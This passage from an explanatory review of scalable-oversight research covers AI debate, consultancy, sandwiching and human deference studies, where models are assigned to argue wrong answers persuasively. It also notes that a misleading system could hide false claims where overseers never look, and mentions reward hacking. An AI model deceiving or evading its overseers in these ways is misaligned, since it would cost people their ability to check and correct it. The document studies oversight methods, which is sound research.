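The remaining errors also suggest that the judges had the skills they needed and could usually draw the right conclusion when they saw the right passage. In 67 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. Judges had overlooked or misread something in 25 percent, and had made an invalid leap of logic in only 2 percent.

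These experiments show that debate can largely make up for information that judges lack. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show the same for skill, and their own trials without a hidden text found no benefit from debate. The programmers in Wen's experiment faced something closer to a lack of skill.

Closing information gaps would still be valuable. An AI system might base its answer on 10,000 pages of company records that a human overseer could understand but could not read in full. In the human debates, judges reached 84 percent accuracy after seeing about 970 characters of stories that averaged 27,700. If something similar held for much larger collections of documents, people could check answers based on far more text than they have time to read. Nobody has shown this yet, and it is harder for an honest debater to find the decisive passage in 10,000 pages than in a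 short story.

### Is debate a form of decomposition?

Like decomposition, these debates replaced the large task of understanding a whole story with a few smaller ones. By the end of a debate, the judge might only need to decide whether the narrator's remark about Gorb expresses admiration or disbelief.

But none of these teams split a question into subquestions or gave different judges different parts. The arrangement was closer to displayed decomposition, with an opponent added to point out errors and omissions. The only separate check was by software, which tested whether each quotation was genuine. The judge still had to decide what the quotations meant, which mattered most, and which answer they supported together. Ordinary reading skill is enough to do this for a short story, but doing it for a page of chemistry would require a chemist's knowledge.

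Khan and colleagues acknowledge that this is looser than the original proposal for debate, in which the judge rules on only one disputed point. Their result supports the principle behind decomposition, that a person can judge a conclusion without examining everything it rests on. It is much weaker evidence for distributed decomposition, because nobody tested whether judges who each saw one disputed point would do as well as judges who saw the whole debate.

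Ought's film-review experiment, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument, came closer to that test, and accuracy was at most 69 percent. The two results are not directly comparable, because Ought used different questions and allowed only quotations as rebuttals. Still, they suggest that the success on QuALITY came from informed opponents choosing the evidence and answering each other, rather than from making each judge's task as small as possible.

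Some questions are also hard to narrow down to a few passages. Khan and colleagues considered the correct answer hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26 percent of the debates that judges got wrong. The answer to a question about a story's mood, for example, may depend on a little evidence from every page. Michael and colleagues expect a similar problem with expert intuition, which people build up from many examples and may be unable to justify briefly. A debater could then know the right answer but have no brief evidence to show the judge.

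## Does the help still work when the judge lacks skill and not just the text?

The judges in the story debates lacked only the text, whereas the non-chemist lacks the skill to tell whether the reasons are sound, even after studying them for hours. Several teams have tested whether debate helps judges who are closer to the non-chemist's position. Three of the experiments below used people as judges, and the rest used language models. Their results need to stay separate because a model may already know the answer from its training, or may handle a debate badly for reasons that don't apply to people.

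### Hidden articles and visible problems

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues had two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate each other and gave the transcripts to four language models to judge, three of them weaker than the debaters. They drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In three datasets, the debaters had an article the judge could not see. In five others, on subjects such as maths, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The ninth had questions about images, which everyone could also see.

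When there was a hidden article, three of the four judges did better after a debate than when they answered alone, though not as well as when they read the article. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, gained nothing. On the five datasets with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Effect of debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
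| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No reliable difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative, since Gemma may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Those rows show little or no benefit. Debate did beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants argue for a wrong answer.

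The comparison is useful because the debaters and judges were the same throughout. Debate worked when the judge lacked a text but mostly stopped working when the judge lacked ability, perhaps because the judge could not use a correct objection even when given one. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates that the strongest judge got wrong on a set of logic puzzles, which give premises such as "Fae is a cat" and ask what follows. In 11 of the 12, the judge had made a logical error of its own, although the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Human judges in the story debates rarely failed in this way.

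Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the language models acting as judges were poorly prepared. Developers train and test these models mainly on answering questions directly, so the models have less practice reading two opposing arguments. If poor preparation did affect the judges, the results understate how much debate could help a judge with practice, and they may not show how much it would help human judges.

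### People who could not program

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an experiment by a team at New York University that wanted a large skill gap between human judges and AI debaters. The team hired five people with no programming experience, all of whom had already worked as judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. The judges saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the output the program would produce. They could question the AI debaters or consultant and use a search engine.

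One program counted the even and odd numbers below 12 that read the same in both directions. The answer choices were four even and six odd, or ten even and two odd. The first is right, since the even ones are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the odd ones are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11.

The team ran two small pilots, with ten debates and ten consultancies in each:

| Pilot | AI system | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
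|---|---|---|---|
| Easier programs | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Harder programs | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Judges did worse with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was only three verdicts in twenty, and the team did not count it as evidence against debate. They had included consultancy partly to test whether the experiment was valid. A consultant with the wrong answer must be able to fool people regularly to stand in for a future AI system that knows far more than its overseers. No consultant with the wrong answer fooled a judge in either pilot. The one wrong verdict after a consultancy came from a judge who doubted a consultant with the correct answer.

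The models were bad at deceiving people. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked to defend the claim that a program would find a sentence starting with "I" in the text "Hello world", it appealed to the program's "abstract" and "metaphorical" logic, and the judge took this as a sign that the answer was wrong. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on the easier programs it sometimes switched sides and argued for the correct answer. Harder programs reduced this problem, but they also led the debater with the correct answer to make many more mistakes. The team dropped the project in that form.

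The skill gap was also smaller than the team had intended. One judge reported working through the computation step by step without help, which is possible for the palindrome program if someone can guess what the lines mean. The judges made little use of the search engine, averaging about two searches per session or fewer, and some searched for a variable name without realising that the programmer had made it up. A more capable dishonest debater could have invented a false but consistent account of how the programming language works, and judges who did not know what to look up would have had no way to catch it. The pilots therefore provide little evidence on whether debate can close a skill gap, but they show how hard it is to build a fair test from AI systems trained to be honest.

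### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a more recent paper by Carro, Mester and colleagues, reports the largest test with human judges who lacked expertise. It analyses 507 human judgments about ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Its advantage over the judges was its much greater general knowledge, not access to a secret document.

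Each participant first chose which of two general statements about a topic was true. They then chose between two more specific statements, read three rounds of debate about those, and chose again. Participants were not allowed to look anything up. Of the 507 judgments, 92 came from people who judged one debate alone and answered the same question before and after it. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, an improvement unlikely to be due to chance. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who read a consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

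The starting figure of 41.3 percent is below chance. About half of the judges began with a false general belief. Someone who thinks that no supersonic passenger aircraft ever worked, for example, will naturally believe that the United States studied the idea in the 1970s and gave up, when in fact it banned such flights. Carro and colleagues chose this split to see whether debate could correct people as well as mislead them. When too many participants held either belief, the researchers randomly dropped some of the larger group.

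With 92 people, the final accuracy of 57.6 percent is close enough to 50 that it could be luck. Two other groups also read debates and answered the same questions before discussing them with other people or with AI systems. Across all three groups, about 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent. The final figure is reliably better than guessing, but the gain is about ten points instead of sixteen.

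Carro and colleagues did not have experts answer the questions. An expert would presumably get nearly all of them right, since they cover facts such as whether astronomers have used the James Webb Space Telescope to confirm a planet outside the solar system. Even at 59 percent, the judges were much closer to guessing than to an expert's likely accuracy.

Combining judges helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges in threes and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the question after a debate added nothing. After debates, confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, since people who were at least 75 percent confident were right about 74 percent of the time. Consultancies made it a poor guide by raising average confidence from 57 to 73 percent without making anyone more accurate.

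### Nothing to check

These participants' problem differed somewhat from the non-chemist's, because most of them could have answered the questions with a few minutes and an encyclopedia. Carro and colleagues say that their questions were simple in structure and hard only because they required specialised facts, so the experiment tests judges who lack knowledge more than judges who lack reasoning ability.

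But the participants also lacked the verified quotations that judges in the story debates had, where software marked which ones were genuine. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, one side said that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that American regulators had banned civil supersonic flights over the country in 1973. The other side replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The judges could only decide which account sounded more plausible. Some of the drop from near-expert accuracy may therefore come from the lack of trusted evidence. If so, giving judges a reliable reference work might recover much of it.

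Debate did seem to teach people something beyond the answer to one question. Another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, almost the same rate as people who answered the question they had read about. But the result is not reliably better than guessing, and the researchers had told the debaters to keep to a consistent general position, which made it easier to apply a conclusion from one question to the other.

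### Did people who already held the scientific view gain more?

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 judges with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o argued for and against 121 claims, such as whether homemade masks block viruses less well than surgical ones, and both sides could cite scientific sources. The judges asked questions between rounds and completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

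Overall, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues say that people with mainstream beliefs benefited most, by 15.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for sceptics. This looks like the expertise pattern in another form, with debate helping mainly those who already had a sound view of the subject. But the 15.2 points are the difference between mainstream judges' final accuracy after debate and their final accuracy after consultancy. The table shows what happened to each group, together with the two groups in the experiment by Carro and colleagues:

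| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Unfamiliar science, true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Unfamiliar science, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics by the same amount, about seven points. About half of the 15.2 points comes from consultancy making mainstream judges worse. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer 39.5 percent of the time and sceptics 60.9 percent. Perhaps a confident adviser with citations can more easily persuade people who generally trust scientific authority. The difference between the groups could also be chance, since the test of whether the choice of protocol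 mattered more for one group was inconclusive.

The mainstream judges were not experts on these claims either, and started only two points ahead of the sceptics. Someone can hold the accepted view about vaccines without knowing how well a homemade mask works. The study therefore does not support the idea that debate mainly helps people who could already judge the question.

If anything, the other experiment suggests the opposite. People who began with a false general belief gained 24 points from debate, while those who began with a true one gained 9. Neither gain is statistically reliable by itself, and the first group had far more room to improve. People who choose badly the first time also tend to do somewhat better on a second try, regardless of what they read. The people with a false belief were still wrong more often than right after the debate, so even if debate helps them more, it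 may leave them too inaccurate to provide useful oversight.

### What a weak model judge needs

The human experiments do not show why debate sometimes fails. Experiments with language models as judges are more informative because researchers can run thousands of debates and vary one model at a time.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was a version of consultancy in which the strong model defended its solution without a critic. No model had to argue for an answer it had not chosen, which makes this a fairer baseline than consultancy in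 which the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

An earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako with smaller models had found no meaningful benefit from debate. With more capable models, debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings, mostly because judges stopped accepting wrong solutions. Two conditions separated the successes from the failures:

- **The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.** Being better at solving the problems was not enough. In all five pairings the strong model solved more of them than the judge, but in the two failures it was no better than the judge at classifying solutions.
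- **The judge had to check the critic's objection.** In the three successes, judges did some checking of their own in at least 91 percent of the debates they got right. In the failures, this happened in 31 and 53 percent, and less often than when there was no critic. Those judges tended to summarise what the critic had said.

An example in the first version of a related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, shows both conditions. The problem was to build a tree (a set of points that branch out from a root) in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a given total. The proposed program ruled out a total only if it was smaller than the number of points. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with n points has a total of at least 2n − 1, and suggested trying three points with a total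 of three. The root's branch contains all three points and each of the other two contains at least one, so the total must be at least five. The judge worked through this and rejected the program.

The judge could check the small calculation that a stronger model had found for it without becoming an expert programmer, which is what decomposition is supposed to make possible. In one of the failures, a critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. This was easy enough to check, but the judge did not look at the program. It wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and accepted the solution.

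In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues rewrote the post and added maths problems. They count debate as a success in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects. The table uses their measure, macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Guessing scores about 0.5. The table also includes a condition where the judge saw the problem and the solution but no arguments.

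| Subject | Strong model / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
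| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The first row is the most encouraging. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the logic puzzles, but with a debate it became very good at recognising correct solutions. The maths results are weaker than the count of five successes suggests. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy only because consultancy had made the judge worse, and the judge did as well with no arguments as with debate. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate clearly helped in three combinations and slightly in a fourth.

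A commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate, because it penalises judges who nearly always agree, as judges tend to after a consultancy. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which showed gains over consultancy of 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successes. The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a critic free to agree and with no reason to mislead is more like an assistant to the judge than an opponent. These experiments therefore do not show what would happen if one of the strong models were trying to deceive.

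### Do the weakest judges gain least?

The model judges show something like the expertise pattern. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in the 2024 experiments, gained nothing from debate, even when the article was hidden from it. Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge in the 2026 experiments, also gained nothing in either subject. A judge apparently needs some minimum ability to use an argument. But Qwen3-4B also had the weakest critic, so it may have gained nothing because the help was poor.

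Two other studies suggest that the form of the help also matters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained debaters using a model judge's verdicts, then repeated the experiment with a deliberately weakened judge. An extra turn, in which the first debater answered the critic, helped the weakened judge more than the standard one, and raised its accuracy almost to the level the standard judge reached without that turn. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their debaters, who may not have learned to use the extra turns well.

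*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a cooperative procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better with the cooperative procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did about 3 percent worse. The researchers think that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed solution than to referee a sophisticated argument. But the two advisers can agree on something false, and the judge then hears no objection.

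So a weak judge that doesn't benefit from one kind of help may still benefit from another. The same is probably true of people, although none of these studies tested that.

### How much of the near-expert result survives?

Treating a perfect score as the expert figure allows a rough comparison of how much debate helped human judges across experiments. On that measure, the story debates run by Khan and colleagues closed 70 percent of the gap between unaided judges and experts. The COVID-19 debates closed about 19 percent (6.9 of a possible 36.8 points). The debates on unfamiliar science closed about 28 percent for the 92 people who judged alone, or 20 percent for all 324 who read a debate on the question they answered.

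The drop may have causes other than missing skill. The story judges had been selected and trained, and they could rely on verified quotations. Participants in the other two experiments had committed to an answer before they read anything, which may have made them reluctant to change it. In the comparison by Kenton and colleagues, which avoids most of these differences, the benefit still shrank when there was no hidden text, but the judges were language models.

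Human judges are still safer with two opposing advisers than with one, at least on factual questions that non-experts find hard. They have reached near-expert accuracy only in the story experiments. None of the human experiments covered here combined difficult reasoning with a debater who could argue well for a wrong answer, so the skill gap that matters most remains largely untested with human judges.

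The two conditions from the model experiments suggest that such a test would find the critic helps the non-chemist only with some objections. A strong AI critic would easily meet the first condition, because it would be much better than the non-chemist at recognising a wrong answer. The second would depend on the objection, because the non-chemist has to be able to check it. They could count the atoms in a ring, but they would have to take the critic's word for which side of the molecule a reagent approaches from. Lay people would have to do the same with many of the subtasks in the graduate science questions.

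## Were assisted non-experts judging the answer or deferring to the model?

Suppose chemists get 90 percent of a set of questions right, an AI system gets 88 percent and non-chemists get 50 percent. A non-chemist who copies every answer from the system also scores 88 percent. That closes 38 points of the 40-point gap, a performance gap recovered of 0.95, but the person has not overseen the system and would copy its answers even if all of them were wrong.

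Assisted accuracy therefore has to be compared with the deference baseline, the accuracy a person would get by always accepting the model's answer. People often fall short of it. In a lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with about 90 percent accuracy were right 76 percent of the time, much better than chance but about 13 points worse than if they had accepted every prediction.

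Deference cannot explain every result so far, because the programmers in Wen's experiment started from programs that were already faulty, and a debate judge hears two opposing answers. But deference is a serious possibility whenever one model gives one answer, as in the first sandwiching experiment.

### Two tasks and a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues ran that experiment in 2022 with an Anthropic chatbot and two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU has exam questions at levels from high school to professional. QuALITY has questions about stories, and the five-minute limit was too short to read a 5,000-word story. For each task, five people answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and a different 100 without it. They could question the chatbot however they liked, and they saw the correct answer after each question.

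| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals with the chatbot recovered 55 percent of the gap on MMLU and 63 percent on QuALITY. They also beat the deference baseline by about ten points on both tasks, even when that baseline used the best prompting method. They were worse at judging when they were right. The group's pooled answer had the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 MMLU questions and was correct on 81 percent of them.

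The table leaves out one of the five people in each group. Without help, the person left out of the MMLU group got 84 percent of the questions right, while the other four averaged 57 percent. In the QuALITY group, the person left out got 89 percent and the others averaged 49 percent. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but thought these two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading.

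The exclusion was meant to protect the main assumption of sandwiching, that the non-experts lack some knowledge or skill the model can provide. Someone who scores 84 percent alone is supervising a model weaker than they are, which is not the problem scalable oversight is meant to solve. But excluding the strongest person also lowered the unaided averages, which would otherwise have been about 63 percent on MMLU and 57 percent on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases where assistance doesn't help. But it doesn't affect the model's own score, so it probably doesn't explain why people with the chatbot did better than the chatbot alone.

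### Answering what you know and copying the rest

A person using a model can score ten points higher than the model alone without judging any of its answers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found signs in the transcripts that this had happened on MMLU. Participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best on questions where they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

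Some arithmetic shows how far that strategy can go. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right on a share m of the questions, whether or not the person knows them. If the person answers what they know and copies the rest,

accuracy = k + (1 − k)m

This is k(1 − m) better than the model alone. If the person knows 30 percent of the answers and the model is right 70 percent of the time, together they score 79 percent, a gain of nine points. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, they score 96.5 percent, a gain of only 1.5 points. The gain comes entirely from questions the person can answer and the model gets wrong, so it shrinks as those questions become rarer and is zero if the model is right on everything the person knows.

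The formula fits the MMLU result closely. Participants scored 57.2 percent without the model. If they knew some answers and guessed among four options on the others, they knew about 43 percent. Taking the model's answer on the rest, with the model right 57.2 percent of the time, would give them 75.6 percent, and they actually scored 75.4. The match is probably partly luck. People and models tend to know the same easy facts, which would lower the prediction, while participants could get better answers by asking the chatbot to explain its steps, which would raise it. Still, participants could have reached a score like that without evaluating the chatbot's arguments.

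The message counts are weaker evidence than the arithmetic, because hard questions take more messages and lead to more wrong answers even when someone cross-examines the model skilfully. Participants also said they had learned to trust the chatbot on facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, which is at least a crude way of judging its answers.

The QuALITY result is harder to attribute to deference. Recchia and colleagues found no link between accuracy and the number of messages, and they note that people who had no time to read the story could not have answered many questions from their own knowledge. Participants described asking the chatbot for a quotation that contained the answer, then checking it against the story. This resembles checking a leaf and, as in the story debates, required only ordinary reading skill.

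### Checking a model that is usually right

For their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The model was right 75 percent of the time, which served as the baseline because participants could match it by always deferring to the model.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time. People with only the chatbot did reliably worse, at 69 percent. People who also saw both arguments were right 73 percent of the time, not reliably different from the model alone.

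In a longer preprint of the same work, Recchia and colleagues (2025) also looked separately at the questions the model got wrong. On those, people who had seen both arguments were more accurate than people who had not. This is encouraging, because those are the questions that need an overseer. But the finding was exploratory, and a planned test found no effect of the arguments on people's ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

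The preprint's description of the conversations shows that people seldom caught an error. Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly when asked directly, for a total of 192. They got 72 of these right, or 38 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had supported the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people had found contradictions in its replies or pieced together the right answer from them. So there was clear evidence of someone seeing through a wrong answer in only about a fifth of the 192 cases. Looking for contradictions would fail against a model whose false answers are consistent.

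The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. For each question, they read its answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The list of research questions was a simple form of decomposition. One problem asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Its list suggested looking up the two verbs separately, then checking the grammar of the rest. The lists didn't measurably improve accuracy, even though anyone can do a step like looking up a verb. People with the lists were right 73 percent of the time and people without them 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.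 Neither group beat the 75 percent they would have got by accepting every answer.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several participants said they took the answer to be correct because they had found nothing that specifically contradicted it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone can check several true claims in an argument, become more confident with each one, and never reach the false claim. The lists of research questions did little to counter this bias. When specialists reviewed the lists for the problems GPT-4 had got wrong, they thought only 39 percent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

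The preprint also reports results for ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73 percent of the time, so people alone, GPT-4 alone and the two together all scored between 73 and 75 percent. If the errors of people and GPT-4 were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 93 percent of the questions, so people might have been able to correct many of GPT-4's errors if they had not seen its answer first. This is weak evidence, because the ten were not part of the randomised experiment and their scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent.

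### Corrections and spoiled answers

Overall accuracy combines two things that an overseer can do to a model's answers. They can correct wrong ones and they can spoil right ones. Let q₁ be the person's accuracy on questions the model gets right, and q₀ their accuracy on questions it gets wrong. Then

accuracy = m q₁ + (1 − m) q₀

Someone who always defers has q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, and scores m. To beat that, a person has to correct more answers than they spoil:

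(1 − m) q₀ > m (1 − q₁)

Beating the model's own accuracy becomes much harder as models improve. Suppose an overseer corrects half of the model's errors. If the model is right 75 percent of the time, the overseer can change one in six of its correct answers to wrong ones and still match its accuracy. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, they can do this to only one in 38. An overseer whose skill stays the same could therefore beat this year's model but fall short of a more accurate one next year.

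An assisted non-expert who scores lower than they would by always deferring to the model can still be useful. If the model is 95 percent accurate and the person corrects half of its errors but spoils one in twenty of its right answers, they score about 93 percent. But they object to only about 7 percent of the answers, and those contain half of the model's errors, so their objections would be a good guide to which answers need a closer look. A study that reports only overall accuracy would miss this. Accuracy on the model's errors is not enough by itself, since a person who rejects every answer scores 100 percent there when each question has two options. A convincing test has to compare people with the deference baseline and report their accuracy separately on the questions the model gets right and wrong.

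Besides splitting questions into subtasks, Shi and colleagues tried showing raters up to three candidate answers from the model Claude Sonnet, in random order, with a short reason for each. The overall accuracy of three-person panels hardly changed, going from 62.5 to 61.7 percent, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. As with the subtasks, some of this drop may reflect differences between the groups of raters. Raters did badly even when the list included the correct answer. On a set of questions about deceptive AI systems, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the correct answer was also listed, only 11 percent of those who picked from the list chose the correct one. Xu and colleagues had similarly found that showing people two candidate answers gave no reliable benefit when the model was wrong.

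The story debates partly pass this test, since their judges had no single answer to accept. But in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, a model that could read the whole story was right 92.5 percent of the time, so someone who accepted its answers would probably have scored higher than the judges' 88 percent.

In open consultancy, a model argues for whichever answer it favours, instead of one that the researchers assign. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which an oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. This is a fair challenge to debate, but it doesn't rule debate out. Debate is meant for situations where the model might have reasons to defend a wrong answer, and open consultancy's good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how well it would work in those situations.

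### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did find a way to beat the deference baseline with a model that was better than people overall. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they asked people to judge whether individual sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate, and built an AI fact-checker for the same task. The fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. It was right on 87.7 percent of 1,918 sentences. People working alone with a search engine were right 75.1 percent of the time, so on average they would have done better to accept the fact-checker's verdicts.

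Jain and colleagues therefore sent people only the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right on 60.5 percent of these, while the majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3 percent. Using people's votes on those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts on the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

They then tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, each with different people. Only showing people the search results and selected quotations, without the reasoning or the verdicts, reliably improved overall accuracy. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, this help raised people's accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When the verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent with this help and 61.5 percent without any, a difference that could be due to chance.

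Adding the claim-by-claim reasoning and verdicts turned the output into a displayed decomposition. People's accuracy rose to about 86 percent when the fact-checker was right but fell well below the unaided level when it was wrong, so overall they did no better than without help. Showing the reasoning without verdicts did no reliable harm but produced no reliable overall gain. Showing two opposing sets of reasoning and verdicts, a rough form of debate, made no reliable difference in either case. This may be weak evidence about debate in general, because the developers had not trained the fact-checker to argue both sides and people had twice as much to read.

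A likely explanation is that quotations save people the work of searching but leave them to decide what the evidence shows. This assumes they can understand the quotations, which was reasonable for everyday facts but would be less reasonable for a page of chemistry.

When people saw quotations and enough of them voted on each uncertain sentence, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the fact-checker alone. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. In a later round with more practised people, the quotations no longer made a reliable difference. Showing everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. When people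 rated all the sentences instead of just the uncertain ones, none of the help made them more accurate than the fact-checker.

The success also depends on the fact-checker having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. It made about 236 errors, only about 111 of which were on the 280 sentences that people saw. The other 125 were on sentences where its confidence was high, so no person could correct them. A system trying to mislead its overseers would presumably put its false claims in sentences like these.

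## What can decomposition offer when no one is an expert in the whole task?

Every sandwiching experiment needs experts to supply the right answers, so it stops working once the model is more accurate than they are. Suppose the best available experts get 65 percent of the questions right. An overseer who was always right would agree with them only on those questions, and a study that graded against the experts' answers would count the other 35 percent as the overseer's mistakes.

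People with a doctorate in the relevant subject, or working towards one, scored about 65 percent on GPQA's graduate science questions. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reports 59.5 percent for GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The experts and the model may not have answered the same set of questions. Still, experts who lead such a small model by only about six points can hardly serve as the reference for the much stronger models of late 2026.

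Researchers can keep testing oversight with questions whose answers they know in some other way, for instance because an experiment has since settled them. They can also run sandwiching experiments with an older, weaker model. Both kinds of test show how well a method works on tasks that somebody can score. Concluding that it works as well on tasks that nobody can score is an extrapolation.

Even when no one person can judge a whole task, people may be able to judge parts of it. In some tasks, each part has its own expert. In others, someone may be able to rework a part so that checking it takes no expertise.

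### Specialists who can only say no

Suppose a patient's illness could belong to any of four branches of medicine. An AI system names a branch, and no doctor in the hospital knows all four well enough to check its answer. A cardiologist may still be able to say that the illness is not a heart disease. Yin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) use answers like this in a method they call partitioned human supervision.

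Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. For each question, someone picks one specialist at random and asks only whether that specialist's answer is right. If the specialist says yes, the question is settled; otherwise, only that answer is ruled out.

The noes are enough to estimate the AI system's accuracy, A. When the system is right, its answer cannot be the one that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong answers. Choosing the specialist at random makes every wrong answer equally likely to be the one ruled out, so the two coincide with probability 1 ÷ (K − 1). The overall rate of matches, q, is therefore

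q = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1)q

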